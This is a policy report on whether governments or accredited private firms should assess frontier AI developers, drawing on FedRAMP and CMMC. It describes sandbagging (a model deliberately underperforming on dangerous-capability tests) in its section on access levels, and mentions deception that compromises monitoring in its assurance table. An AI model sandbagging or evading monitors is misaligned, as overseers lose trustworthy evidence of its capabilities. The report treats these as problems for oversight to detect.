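# Government or accredited private assessors for AI systems: when each makes sense

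## Who can assess an AI developer, and what does the assessor do?

A small number of companies, which policymakers call frontier developers, train the most capable artificial intelligence models. Each law sets its own threshold for which companies count. Much of the information an outsider would need to judge the risks of these models is confidential, including how the company trained them, what its own tests found and how well it guards them against theft. An assessment is any outside check of such a developer or its systems, whether by testing, inspection or audit.

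A government that wants an AI developer assessed has two main options. In a government-conducted assessment, public employees collect and judge the evidence themselves. The government can instead rely on third-party assessors, which are private organisations separate from the developer, and officially approve them in some way, as the US government does with assessors of cloud services under its FedRAMP programme. In practice, a government can combine the two, because an assessment involves several tasks and it can keep some and delegate the rest.

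### Four things to check in one company

Suppose a company called Larkfield has trained a new model and wants to release it next month. Under its frontier AI framework (a developer's written rules for identifying and reducing catastrophic risks), Larkfield must hold back any model that could substantially help a novice make a biological weapon, unless strong safeguards are in place.

An assessor might start with the model's dangerous capabilities. The evidence includes the model's scores on sets of expert questions and transcripts of specialists trying to get useful help from it. The assessor wants a copy of the model with its refusals removed for these tests, because a refusal doesn't show what the model could have answered.

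To test safeguards, the assessor needs a different copy of the system, exactly as customers will get it, with every filter on. A team then attacks it. It also helps if the assessor can turn off individual filters to learn which ones stop the attacks.

The weights are the numbers that training produced, and anyone who steals them can run the model without Larkfield's filters. An assessor can learn almost nothing about how secure the weights are by questioning the model. The evidence comes from penetration testers (people hired to break in), access logs and a visit to the data centre.

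Evidence of a developer's governance includes release checklists, approval records, incident reports, and interviews with staff about whether anyone follows the written procedure.

An evaluation tests what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. An audit checks an organisation's practices and claims against a stated standard. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic examination, by someone qualified, of what an organisation does, records, builds and claims, so that others can trust its statements or its compliance with a standard. A *frontier AI* audit, as the paper uses the term, must also be done by a third party with deep, secure access to information the public cannot see. Such an audit can include evaluations, but an evaluation alone is not an audit.

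The value of an audit against a "stated standard" depends on the standard. If Larkfield's framework promises only that the company will "consider" biological risks, an auditor can confirm that it did so without making anyone safer. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that no generally accepted set of criteria is yet detailed enough for auditing frontier AI, and they want auditors to apply laws and industry best practice as well as the developer's own promises.

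They also warn against what they call abstraction errors, where an assessor is right about the part it examined but wrong about the company. Larkfield's flagship could pass every test while nobody examines an internal research model with wider permissions. Someone could loosen a filter a week after the assessor leaves. The public product could be well defended while the servers that store the weights are poorly defended. They therefore say an audit should cover the whole company, including its computing hardware, since unexplained computing power may point to an undisclosed training run. Hardly any organisation has all the skills for such a broad audit, so a lead auditor would have to bring in subcontractors.

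### Writing the method, collecting, judging, acting

An assessment follows the same steps whatever is being assessed. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024), a study of nine high-risk industries, distinguishes developing the audit, collecting the evidence and judging it. The paper leaves out what happens afterwards for brevity, but this report adds it as a fourth step because, for a regulator, it is the purpose of an audit.

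In the biological weapons test at Larkfield, someone has to choose the questions and tasks and decide what score would be worrying, which determines much of the outcome before testing begins. Someone then runs the tests, which can take serious engineering work. Next, someone must judge whether, for example, 60 per cent on laboratory troubleshooting is dangerous, whether the testers tried hard enough, and whether more tests are necessary. Finally, someone decides whether to delay the release, demand better safeguards, or let it go ahead.

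Different bodies can hold each of these roles. Government scientists with access to classified threat information could write the tasks. A private laboratory could run them on Larkfield's own servers, with Larkfield's engineers keeping the machines working. The scientists could then judge the scores, and a regulator with legal powers could act on the judgement. Calling this arrangement "government" or "private" would leave out most of what matters. If the laboratory instead wrote and judged the tests and the government only received a certificate, the same organisations would produce a very different check.

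The older field of conformity assessment, which tests and certifies products from toys to aircraft parts, also keeps these jobs separate. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes "determination", which is gathering evidence by test, inspection or audit, from "attestation", the formal statement that the object meets the requirements. A test does not include an attestation, so if Larkfield announces that an outside laboratory tested its model, the public learns who collected some evidence but not whether the laboratory was satisfied. The guide also describes surveillance, which is repeating some of the checks so that the statement stays true, and which may be most of the work for software that changes weekly.

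### Four kinds of assessor

Stein and colleagues sort the candidates into four types and compare them on independence, resources, competence and access.

Larkfield's in-house staff know the product best and can see everything, but they answer to the people who want the release to go ahead. Their work is not an outside assessment, though outside assessors constantly rely on it.

A firm that Larkfield chooses and pays brings specialists, and a market of such firms can grow and shrink with demand. But the firm has an incentive to be lenient, because leniency gives it a better chance of being hired again. A rule that the fee may not depend on the result does not remove that incentive.

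If a public body appoints the auditing firm, the firm should have more incentive to report accurately, because it has to please someone who wants the truth. Stein and colleagues call this only a potential benefit, because many publicly appointed auditors have conflicts of interest in practice, for instance from also selling consulting. Public tendering is also slow, and a firm without security clearances may not be able to see the material it needs.

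The last option is for the public body to do the assessment itself. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) both test advanced models before release. A public body can have security clearances and a legal mandate to demand access, and it works under public scrutiny. But it cannot easily add staff at short notice, and it tends to build expertise only in risks the public cares about. It can also be subject to political influence, even though it is independent of the company. Brundage and colleagues list a lower chance of politically motivated investigations as an advantage of private auditors.

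These are idealised types, and a real organisation can move between them. For example, a laboratory that Larkfield hires becomes a different kind of assessor when an agency sends it instead.

### Who checks the checker?

*Conformity assessment* (2020), published jointly by the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC), provides the standard terms for these relationships. A first party is the person or organization that provides the thing being assessed, or that is itself being assessed. An outside consultant who works on the provider's behalf and under its control also counts as first party, so Larkfield's internal audit would still be internal if it hired such a consultant to do it. A second party has a user's interest in the thing being assessed, as a buyer does. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user's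 interest in the thing being assessed.

ISO/IEC and NIST have classified government assessors differently. ISO/IEC's examples of second parties include purchasing agencies, consumer groups, and regulators that protect consumers and the public. By that classification, a regulator testing Larkfield's model would be a second party. An older NIST page, *Learn the Basics*, put government in a fourth category because of its unique role in regulatory checks.

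According to a NIST slide, a third party has no interest in the deal between seller and buyer but does have a financial interest in the assessment. ISO/IEC distinguishes independence, which means freedom from another organisation's control, from impartiality, which means objectivity about the outcome. A firm can therefore be independent without being impartial.

Governments have three main instruments for dealing with this, and people often run them together.

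*Accreditation* is formal confirmation by an authoritative body that an assessor is competent and impartial enough for a defined task. Accreditation to test network security does not show that an assessor can test an AI system for knowledge of pathogens. The accrediting body's authority can come from government, contracts or market acceptance, so an accreditation scheme need not involve the state. Carnahan and Phelps explain that the accrediting body declares its own compliance with a separate standard, and that similar bodies may also review one another.

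*Licensing* is government permission to act as an assessor, which the government can revoke. The government agency itself checks the assessor. Carnahan and Phelps describe two similar American schemes, under the names "recognition" and "approval". The Occupational Safety and Health Administration recognises private laboratories that test workplace products, and continues to audit them. The Federal Communications Commission approves private bodies to certify radio devices, and requires them to re-check samples of the devices they have certified and report the results every year.

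*Appointment* is narrower, because a public body picks a particular firm for a particular job. It holds the firm to its duties through the terms of the contract and the prospect of another contract.

An agency could combine all three by requiring accreditation, licensing only some of the accredited firms, and assigning one of those to Larkfield. It could also require only accreditation and let Larkfield choose from the list. Both regimes would use "accredited private assessors", possibly the same firms, but the developer would pick its own assessor only in the second.

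For frontier AI, Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the non-profit corporation that has supervised American company auditors since the Enron accounting scandal. The new body would accredit assessors, inspect their work (perhaps by having a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access), and revoke credentials or impose fines. The government would have final approval over its standards.

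### Black boxes, white boxes and trust

An assessor with black-box access can send the model inputs and read the outputs, roughly as a customer can. White-box access lets the assessor examine the model's weights, architecture and training data. Gray-box access lies between the two and might include the model's intermediate reasoning, the raw scores behind each word it produces, or samples of internal logs.

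Assessors with deeper access to a model can find more problems. For example, a model might deliberately underperform on a dangerous-capabilities test, which researchers call sandbagging. This is hard to tell apart from inability by looking only at the model's answers, so a tester who can also examine or retrain the model has a better chance of detecting it.

But the choice of assessor then becomes a security decision. A careless black-box tester can leak some transcripts, but a careless white-box tester could leak the weights, which would defeat every safeguard that depends on Larkfield controlling the model. The findings are also sensitive, since a good report on how to get weapons advice out of a model can be used as instructions for doing so. Export controls may bar foreign nationals from some of the material, and a firm that audits Larkfield and two of its rivals carries commercial secrets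 between them, even unintentionally. Each of these problems reduces the number of organisations that a developer or a government would be willing to let in.

An assessor's access can be limited. The assessor can work on the developer's premises and devices, or in a sealed computing environment, ideally one where the developer can't watch the tests and train its next model to pass them. *Required Evaluations* (2024), from the US Commerce Department's NTIA, lists "structured transparency" among the suggestions the agency received, in which auditors ask specific questions of the data but never hold the data itself. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and UK AISI have tried such a system, built by OpenMined, but only on small models that were not in commercial use. Deep access will still require trusting someone until this technology works at full scale.

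### How much assurance an audit can give

Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of four AI Assurance Levels that combines access, time and independence. They report "very high uncertainty" about the costs.

| Level | Length | Access | Rough cost | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, some reasoning traces, a few internal documents | $300,000–$600,000 | Any deliberate concealment; gaps between documents and practice |
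| 2, moderate | Months | Gray-box access, extensive records, staff interviews | $1 million or more | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, continuous monitoring, the right to examine anything | Several million dollars a year | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous | All of that, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion |

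At level 1, Larkfield's assessor could report that three weeks of testing found no sign that the company's AI system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack. At level 2, the assessor could add that it had repeated a sample of the company's own tests and confirmed that staff followed the release procedure. Both conclusions assume that Larkfield is not lying. Audits try to detect lying only at level 3 and above.

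In January 2026 the authors thought level 1 was achievable immediately, and they counted METR's review of an Anthropic risk report among the first examples. METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and some of its staff co-wrote the paper. The authors expected level 2 to be ready by the middle of the year. If serious investment began soon, they thought level 3 could possibly follow in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027. They recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as the near-term goal for the companies closest to the state of the art.

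The requirements for the assessor increase with the level. Level 1 requires only a single organisation that discloses its conflicts of interest. Level 2 adds accreditation and waiting periods before staff move between auditor and developer, and level 3 requires funding from someone other than the developer. The authors want private organisations to do most of the auditing under public oversight, because they doubt that governments can hire enough specialists or keep pace, and because they don't want one institution to hold all the power over AI. But they think level 4 probably requires government involvement for legitimacy, enforcement and access to national security information. They leave open whether the government should share secrets with a private team or put officials on it.

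## How does FedRAMP's accredited assessor regime work?

FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, checks the security of cloud services that US federal agencies want to use. Before it began in 2011, each agency vetted cloud services itself, and agencies sometimes interpreted the same security requirements differently. Under FedRAMP, a private firm called a third-party assessment organisation (3PAO) assesses the service, and agencies can reuse the results. The General Services Administration (GSA), a federal agency, runs the programme.

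FedRAMP's *Independent Assessment Services*, a web page for assessors, gives two reasons for using private firms. Assessment capacity can grow with industry demand, and cloud companies, rather than taxpayers, pay for the initial assessment.

### One product's route to approval

Suppose a company, Tarnbrook, sells online software for tracking grant applications, and a federal department wants to use it. *Cloud Security* (2024), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which reports to Congress, describes the traditional FedRAMP route.

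Tarnbrook needs the department to act as its sponsor. It can pay a 3PAO for a preliminary assessment to show that it is ready, but this route does not require one. It then writes a system security plan describing how its software meets each control that FedRAMP requires. A control is a single security requirement, such as a rule on encryption or on how users prove their identity, and the controls come from a catalogue that NIST publishes. FedRAMP has separate lists of controls for three levels of service, based on whether a breach would do limited harm, serious harm, or severe or even catastrophic harm. In April 2023, about three quarters of the authorisations in use at the main federal agencies were at the middle level.

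The 3PAO writes a test plan with input from the department, then examines the controls. Its penetration testers attack the system, for example by posing as a customer and trying to get into the part that Tarnbrook's managers use. The 3PAO puts its findings in a security assessment report. Tarnbrook adds a list of the weaknesses and the dates by which it will fix them.

The department reviews all of this and questions both companies. If it accepts the remaining risk, it issues an "authority to operate". FedRAMP then reviews the 3PAO's plan and report, asks for any further fixes, and lists the service as authorised. Another agency can use the same documents to make its own decision. A 3PAO repeats some of the checks periodically.

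Government staff review the evidence twice after the 3PAO finishes. How much these reviews add depends on whether the staff have the time and expertise to disagree with the 3PAO.

### What A2LA checks, and how a firm loses recognition

Tarnbrook can hire only a firm that FedRAMP recognises, and FedRAMP recognises only firms accredited by the American Association for Laboratory Accreditation (A2LA), a private body. A2LA treats 3PAOs as inspection bodies under the international standard ISO/IEC 17020, which covers their competence, impartiality and consistency. A2LA adds FedRAMP's own requirements in a document called R311.

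Many of these requirements concern staff. Under a revision that FedRAMP and A2LA proposed, every assessment would need a senior assessor with at least five years' experience and two professional certifications. Penetration testers would need two years' experience and one certification. They would also have to pass a written test and a practical exercise in which they match faults on a network of Windows and Linux machines to controls in the NIST catalogue.

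A2LA checks each firm every year and reassesses it fully at least every two years. Under the rules FedRAMP (2026) issued in June, a firm has 75 days to correct any problems A2LA finds. If it takes longer, FedRAMP marks the firm as "In Remediation" on its public Marketplace and the firm must produce a corrective action plan. If the accreditation lapses, FedRAMP withdraws recognition at once.

FedRAMP can also act on the quality of a firm's work. It requires complete documents at the first submission, accurate testing, and conclusions free of the client's influence. A firm that falls short may have to submit a corrective action plan. FedRAMP can revoke recognition if a firm uses unqualified staff or assesses a service within two years of advising on it. A second revocation is permanent. The regime combines accreditation with something close to licensing, because a firm can satisfy A2LA and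 still lose the government's permission to work.

One of the newer rules requires a firm to complete at least two assessments every two years. FedRAMP (2026) wanted to remove companies that sought recognition without intending to assess anyone. Some commenters on the proposal had said they paid for accreditation solely to sell advice. FedRAMP responded that the accreditation process does not assess a company's knowledge of FedRAMP or its ability to advise, though customers evidently assume that it does.

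### Throughput, time and cost

FedRAMP was slow for most of its history. By mid-2024, it had authorised fewer than 350 services in ten years, and at least 75 more were waiting for its review, according to FedRAMP (2025). The trade news site FedScoop counted 49 authorisations in fiscal year 2024. The pace then more than doubled, with 114 authorisations by July of fiscal 2025 (GSA, 2025) and 124 by late August (GSA, 2025). The FedRAMP Marketplace, the programme's public database, lists 557 certified services in total.

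Nextgov's *GSA doubles FedRAMP authorizations compared to last year* (2025) reports a GSA estimate of about five weeks per authorisation, down from an average of more than a year. FedRAMP (2025) claimed a time of 30 days or less, but it was counting from submission to authorisation. On the traditional route, Tarnbrook submits only after it has prepared its system and the 3PAO has tested it. GSA's five weeks is probably measured from a similar point. FedRAMP (2025) said by September of that year that the traditional backlog was gone. The government's queue has certainly shrunk, but Tarnbrook's total wait may have shortened by much less.

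Data on costs are poor. Eight of the 13 providers GAO asked gave estimates for 2020 to 2022, which ranged from $300,000 to $3.7 million and averaged about $1.5 million. Four providers left out their own labour and contractors, while three included the cost of rebuilding their infrastructure to meet the rules. One figure, about $367,000, covered only the 3PAO's bill and is within the range that Brundage and colleagues estimate for their most limited AI audit. Sponsoring agencies mostly put their own costs between $69,000 and $400,000 per service.

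FedRAMP later proposed to publish assessors' prices. Nearly all the agencies that commented liked the idea and nearly all the companies objected, so FedRAMP dropped it.

A few firms do much of the assessing. In its own publicity, Schellman (2026) says it was the first 3PAO to assess 200 services on the Marketplace. That number equals more than a third of the 557 certified services listed there, though some of the 200 may not be among them. Coalfire, also in its own publicity, says it is associated with 50.7 per cent of the cases in which agencies reuse a security package.

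### Weak reports and expensive training

Accreditation has not ensured good reports. At a meeting with 3PAOs in fiscal 2024, FedRAMP complained that it kept receiving work that fell below its standards for documentation and for accurate, complete testing. As a result, companies had to submit their packages several times. FedRAMP did not say what share of reports had these faults.

The 3PAOs replied that training junior staff was expensive and stopped their teams from growing. The proposed revision of R311 dropped the certification requirement for junior assessors and cut compulsory training from 32 hours a year to 24. In return, it required at least six hours on each of four subjects, including encryption and diagrams of how data moves through a system. FedRAMP chose these subjects because 3PAOs often made mistakes on them in their reports.

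Some of the 3PAOs' customers also had complaints. Two providers told GAO that 3PAOs did not always fully understand the FedRAMP process, and two said the firms interpreted its requirements inconsistently. One said a 3PAO's reading of a requirement could significantly raise the provider's costs. Another had trouble finding a 3PAO that matched its priorities and budget. GAO's sample was too small to show how typical these experiences were, but inconsistent interpretation is worrying because FedRAMP supplies a written list of controls, which should limit it.

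Some of the weaknesses GAO found were in government. In its 2019 audit, it found that 15 of 24 agencies sometimes used cloud services outside the programme, and nine were still doing so in early fiscal 2023. *GAO Offers Recommendations to Strengthen Federal Cloud Security Practices* (Edwards, 2026) reports that GAO has since urged three agencies to fully implement continuous monitoring and incident response for cloud services. Sound assessments are of limited use if agencies buy services outside the programme or stop monitoring services after they are assessed.

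A provider might also deceive its assessor. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reports that a former employee of the consulting firm Accenture was indicted for allegedly hiding a cloud product's deficiencies from 3PAOs and telling colleagues to conceal its true state during demonstrations. She has pleaded not guilty. Accenture, which was not charged, says it brought the matter to the government's attention.

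### Microsoft's government cloud

ProPublica's investigation of GCC High, a set of Microsoft cloud services for sensitive government data, is the most detailed public account of a FedRAMP review that went badly. ProPublica drew on internal memos, emails and meeting minutes, and interviewed seven current and former government employees and contractors.

Microsoft hired a 3PAO, and the Justice Department did its own review and adopted the product in early 2020. When the package reached FedRAMP that April, reviewers found no diagrams showing where data was encrypted as it moved between servers. Microsoft said drawing them for every service would be too difficult, so the reviewers suggested starting with email alone. Months later Microsoft sent a paper on its encryption strategy that did not show where encryption and decryption took place.

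The two 3PAOs, Coalfire and its successor Kratos, also told FedRAMP privately in 2020 that they could not get the information they needed for a proper assessment, according to a former reviewer. FedRAMP had encouraged 3PAOs to report confidentially any criticism they were unwilling to raise with the clients who paid them. Kratos denies that it would approve a product it could not fully vet and says Microsoft supplied all the required diagrams. GSA told ProPublica that an assessor should state such problems in a formal finding. FedRAMP eventually put Kratos on a corrective action plan. Kratos disagreed with the plan but gave some of its assessors more training.

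In October 2023, FedRAMP ended the review after 480 hours of staff time and 18 technical sessions. Two months later, John Bergin, who represented Microsoft, argued at a meeting that FedRAMP should essentially accept the findings of the 3PAO and the Justice Department, and the department's chief information officer supported him. Bergin told ProPublica that because FedRAMP approves the assessors, it should raise any doubts about their answers with them and not with Microsoft.

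Bergin's argument applies to any accredited regime. Accreditation shows that a firm is generally able to do the work, not that it saw enough of a particular product. A company that has paid an approved assessor and passed has some reason to expect the matter to be settled, but if the government has to accept every approved firm's conclusions, those firms are in effect making the decisions.

A new FedRAMP team reopened the review of Microsoft's GCC High in 2024. The team finished reviewing only two of the product's many services, found fundamental problems with how Microsoft scanned for and fixed vulnerabilities, and said it lacked confidence in the system's overall security. FedRAMP authorised GCC High anyway on 26 December 2024, with conditions and a cover report warning of unknown risks. By then several agencies and many defence contractors depended on the product, and the team wrote in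 its summary that refusing authorisation would affect agencies already using it.

Microsoft disputes much of this account. It says that it provided comprehensive documentation, that FedRAMP had no standard for the diagrams, and that it has met the conditions of the authorisation. Reviewers also told ProPublica that Amazon and Google routinely supplied this kind of detail, so GCC High is poor evidence about a typical authorisation package.

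The review of Microsoft's GCC High shows what can happen when a supplier is powerful and its product is already in use. The 3PAOs apparently knew they had seen too little, but the government learned this in private conversations. FedRAMP's staff identified the missing evidence but could not get it. Because agencies could use GCC High during the review, each year of delay made refusal harder. Public employees conducting the review would have faced the same problem, unless they had the power to keep the product out of use until Microsoft answered.

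### How the assessor's role has changed

FedRAMP's *Updating to 2026 Rules* explains that the original 2011 memorandum directed the programme to set up a system of third-party assessments. Congress put FedRAMP into law with the FedRAMP Authorization Act in December 2022. FedRAMP interprets the Act as directing it to carry out assessments itself, although the Act still lets it use private assessors. FedRAMP's *Phase 2 Pilot Assessment* quotes the relevant section, which allows those assessors to "analyze, validate, and attest to the quality and compliance" of what a provider submits.

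In July 2024 the White House's Office of Management and Budget replaced the 2011 memorandum with M-24-15, which mentions third-party assessors only once, when describing the programme's history. For one kind of approval, now called Program Certification, M-24-15 requires FedRAMP to assess a service's security, though those assessors may still help.

FedRAMP 20x, a redesign that began in 2025, uses more automation and removes the need for an agency sponsor. Under the 2026 rules, Program Certification divides the work as follows.

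| Task | Traditional agency route | Program Certification |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the method | FedRAMP sets the controls; the 3PAO writes a test plan with the agency's input | FedRAMP sets the rules; it no longer requires a separate test plan |
| Collecting evidence | The 3PAO tests the service | The provider supplies evidence; the assessor verifies it and tests whether the measures work |
| Judging it | The 3PAO makes a recommendation; the agency and FedRAMP review the package | FedRAMP makes the official assessment; the assessor gives findings but no overall recommendation |
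| Acting on it | The agency accepts the risk; FedRAMP lists the service | FedRAMP certifies the service; each agency decides whether to use it |

FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* also replaces the name "3PAO" with "independent assessment service". The assessor now gives its findings to the provider, which puts them in its own records. The assessor must check that the provider has not improperly altered them.

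In some ways the assessor's job has become harder. FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) tells assessors to examine the actual security measures, including the underlying code where appropriate, rather than rely on documents or screenshots. For a firewall, FedRAMP distinguishes evidence that blocking rules exist from evidence that they block traffic. Previously, a 3PAO could satisfy some reviewers with a screenshot of the settings.

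The separation between assessor and client is looser in places. During the 20x pilot, FedRAMP let assessors work on systems even if they had advised the provider in the previous two years, and described the assessor as a "helping hand" to the provider. The 2026 rules again require a two-year gap after advising on the same service, but the provider still chooses and pays the assessor. Assessors may still suggest improvements if they stay objective, and FedRAMP says they must keep enough distance to challenge the provider's claims.

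The pilot also let cloud companies that FedRAMP had prioritised for their AI products ask FedRAMP to do the complete assessment itself, without a private assessor. So even a programme developed around private firms allowed the government to conduct assessments when it wanted to move quickly.

FedRAMP's staff may be too few for its larger role. According to ProPublica, it has about two dozen employees and an annual budget of $10 million, the lowest in a decade. Reviewers spent 480 hours on GCC High before FedRAMP ended the talks. At that rate, the 124 services it authorised by August 2025 would have taken nearly 60,000 hours, while two dozen people working full time manage perhaps 48,000 hours in a year. Most products need far less attention than GCC High, but FedRAMP has enough staff for only a few reviews like that one. In a later article on lessons for government use of AI, ProPublica's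 reporter names a lack of resources as one reason why FedRAMP authorised GCC High.

Officials have also given different accounts of what FedRAMP is meant to judge. M-24-15 required FedRAMP to be an expert programme able to analyse and validate providers' security claims. GSA has since told ProPublica that its role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to give agencies enough information to decide. Critics reply that agencies often lack the staff for a thorough review, so they rely on the provider and the assessor it pays. GSA says the programme now has stronger oversight.

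It is too early to know whether the new approach produces better assessments. FedScoop's *FedRAMP 20x widely available to cloud services* reports that the 2026 rules become mandatory in January 2027 and that the traditional framework, Rev5, remains available until June. FedRAMP plans to pilot 20x for its most sensitive class, D, in the first half of fiscal 2027. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026) reported in November that the AI company Perplexity was the first to complete the full 20x process at class C, roughly the old moderate level.

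### What frontier AI has in common with FedRAMP

Perplexity's certificate covers the security of its cloud service, not whether the models behind the service could help someone make a weapon. To use private assessors to assess that risk, a government would need to know how far the conditions that help FedRAMP work also hold for frontier AI.

FedRAMP has hundreds of services to assess, many of them alike. Nearly two thirds of the authorisations in use in April 2023 were for software that customers use over the internet, like Tarnbrook's. A 3PAO can train someone on one of these services and send them to the next. Assessors of frontier AI can't train staff this way, because only a handful of companies train the most capable models and each assessment may need new methods.

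Part of the written control list already exists for protecting a model's weights. That work involves encryption, access controls and penetration testing, which 3PAOs already know, and the NIST catalogue would be a reasonable place to start. An assessor would still have to add controls against an unusually capable thief. No comparable list exists for dangerous capabilities, and Brundage and colleagues found no generally accepted criteria detailed enough for an audit.

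Also, only some tests of AI systems are repeatable. Two competent firms should be able to agree on whether a firewall blocks certain traffic, but they could disagree about whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen, since the answer depends on how skilfully each firm questions the model and what it counts as meaningful help. Private assessors could ask a model a fixed set of questions written by government scientists, but the government would still need people who could tell when the questions had become too easy or the testers had given up too soon.

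A government could also keep the final decision for frontier AI, but it would need legal authority over the developer. Under FedRAMP, an agency is a customer that can decline to buy Tarnbrook's software, and the risk it accepts is mainly to its own data and work. An AI developer can release a model to the public without selling anything to the government, and the people the model might harm have not accepted any risk. To stop that release, officials would have to use their authority before the model was in wide use.

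## How many assessments justify a market of private assessors?

A private assessor has to hire specialists, secure its computers and win official approval before it earns its first fee. It recovers these costs over many jobs, so a market of assessors makes sense only if there is enough work for all of them. FedRAMP has hundreds of cloud services for its assessors to check. The US defence department has far more companies to check, and it planned to split the work under its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) between the companies themselves, private assessors and its own staff.

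### How CMMC divides the work

The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration has renamed the Department of War, relies on about 200,000 companies, according to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026). In 2019 its inspector general found that contractors did not consistently follow its rules for protecting sensitive information. The department set up the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2020 to check whether contractors follow those rules, and revised it in 2024. Each contract's CMMC level depends on how sensitive its information is.

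| Level | Information | Security requirements | Who assesses the contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contract information not meant for the public | 15 | The contractor itself, every year |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110 | The contractor itself or, if the information is defence-related, an accredited private firm, every three years |
| 3 | Critical controlled information | The same 110 plus 24 more | The department's own assessors, every three years |

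The department calls the private firms C3PAOs (CMMC third-party assessment organisations). Its own assessors work for the Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center (DIBCAC).

Estimates of how many contractors need Level 2 certification differ by tens of thousands. CyberSheath, which sells CMMC services, put the number at 118,000 in a Business Wire press release. PreVeil, another vendor, uses about 80,000 in its *CMMC Reform RFI Proposal*. Coalfire Federal's *CFR 32 Digest* (2024), a summary of the department's rule, puts the number of medium and large companies that would need a private assessment at 8,350. It projects 135 assessments in the first year, rising to 4,452 in the fourth. The four-year total is 7,512, so the projection probably leaves out small businesses, which make up about three quarters of the department's suppliers.

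If 80,000 is right, private assessors would have to do about 27,000 assessments a year. In December 2025 there were 92 authorised assessment firms (C3PAOs) and 633 certified assessors. By August 2026 there were more than 110 firms and 1,100 assessors, according to The Cyber AB (2026), the non-profit that accredits the firms. It says about 2,000 contractors had obtained Level 2 certificates since early 2025, or about 18 per firm. To handle 27,000 a year, each firm would have to finish nearly five a week. *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) quotes experts who wanted thousands of third-party assessors instead of about 100.

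Figures on the backlog are incomplete. Elevate Consult's *CMMC Town Hall Reveals Critical Level 2 Updates for Defense Contractors* cites a February 2026 count of 896 final certificates, 36 conditional ones and 110 assessments in progress. PreVeil reports that a shortage of assessors delays contractors, but this count doesn't include companies still waiting for an assessment to start. Among firms seeking to become assessors, GAO counted 14 that were waiting for DIBCAC to assess them and another 14 that had passed but still lacked authorisation.

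The Cyber AB says that building an audit function on this scale inside the department is infeasible. It has an obvious interest in saying so, but a rough calculation supports it. CMMC requires at least three certified assessors for each private assessment. If each of them spent two weeks on it, 27,000 assessments would occupy about 3,600 people full-time for a year. At the same pace, a team of three could assess six AI developers in three months.

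The department does not currently require private assessments. According to the Department of War's *About CMMC*, it suspended the next phase of CMMC in July 2026 and kept only self-assessments and "select government-led assessments". It also stopped new Level 3 requirements, so the only Level 3 assessments during the suspension may be those already scheduled, according to Mondaq's *DoW Review Pauses Parts Of The CMMC Program* (2026). The suspension was still in effect in mid-November.

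The department gave cost as its main reason. It cited Small Business Administration estimates, reported in MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2*, of $593,800 per certification for a small business that needs a private assessor and about $388,600 for one that can assess itself. By those estimates, most of the expense comes from meeting the requirements and documenting compliance, which a contractor would have to pay for no matter who did the assessment. PreVeil puts the assessor's bill at $30,000 to $50,000 for a small or medium-sized business.

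### What the government still has to do

A private market still needs a good deal of government work. Before The Cyber AB can authorise a C3PAO, DIBCAC has to assess the firm's computer systems against the 110 requirements. DIBCAC also assesses The Cyber AB's systems. ISACA, a professional association, certifies individual assessors, but each also needs a government background investigation. The Cyber AB says these investigations take several months and have created a bottleneck. It wants the department to accept commercial background checks, and points out that FedRAMP doesn't require government investigations for assessors working at its low and moderate levels.

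The number of private assessors can grow only as fast as government staff can clear them, and the vetting has not always been thorough. DoD OIG (2025), the inspector general's review of 11 C3PAOs, concluded that the department had not ensured that the authorisation process was implemented effectively. Officials had made sure that the firms met ten of the 12 requirements, but not the other two. Mondaq's *DoD audit flags weaknesses in cybersecurity certification vetting heightening compliance risks* describes some of the inspector general's ten recommendations, including requiring The Cyber AB to verify assessors' credentials and continuing to check firms after their first authorisation.

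The department also had no written plan for a shortage of private assessors. Officials told GAO that a shortage was outside their control and that they could waive the assessment requirement if necessary. GAO replied that waivers would not produce more assessors, and that frequent waivers could defeat the purpose of the programme. A government that conducts its own assessments can also run short of staff, but it can at least decide to hire more.

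### Counting frontier assessments

For frontier AI, the first step is to settle how many developers a rule would cover. Thresholds usually depend on training compute, revenue or spending. According to the opinion newsletter amuse on X, the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would require ongoing private assessment only for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, counting affiliates. The newsletter also quotes OpenAI's Chris Lehane, who wants federal rules to cover "the handful of well-resourced laboratories developing the most capable systems".

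Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are the obvious American candidates. Outsiders can't be certain which of them meet the spending test, because companies don't normally report AI development spending separately. A reasonable guess is that four to seven do, and the examples below use six. A lower threshold might double the number.

The number of assessments also depends on what the rule counts as one assessment. The table assumes, for illustration, that each developer makes eight major releases a year and changes its system every week.

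| What counts as one assessment | Six developers | Twelve developers |
|---|---|---|
| A yearly audit of the whole company | 6 | 12 |
| A check of each major release | 48 | 96 |
| A full check after every weekly change | 312 | 624 |
| Continuous monitoring | 6 permanent teams | 12 permanent teams |

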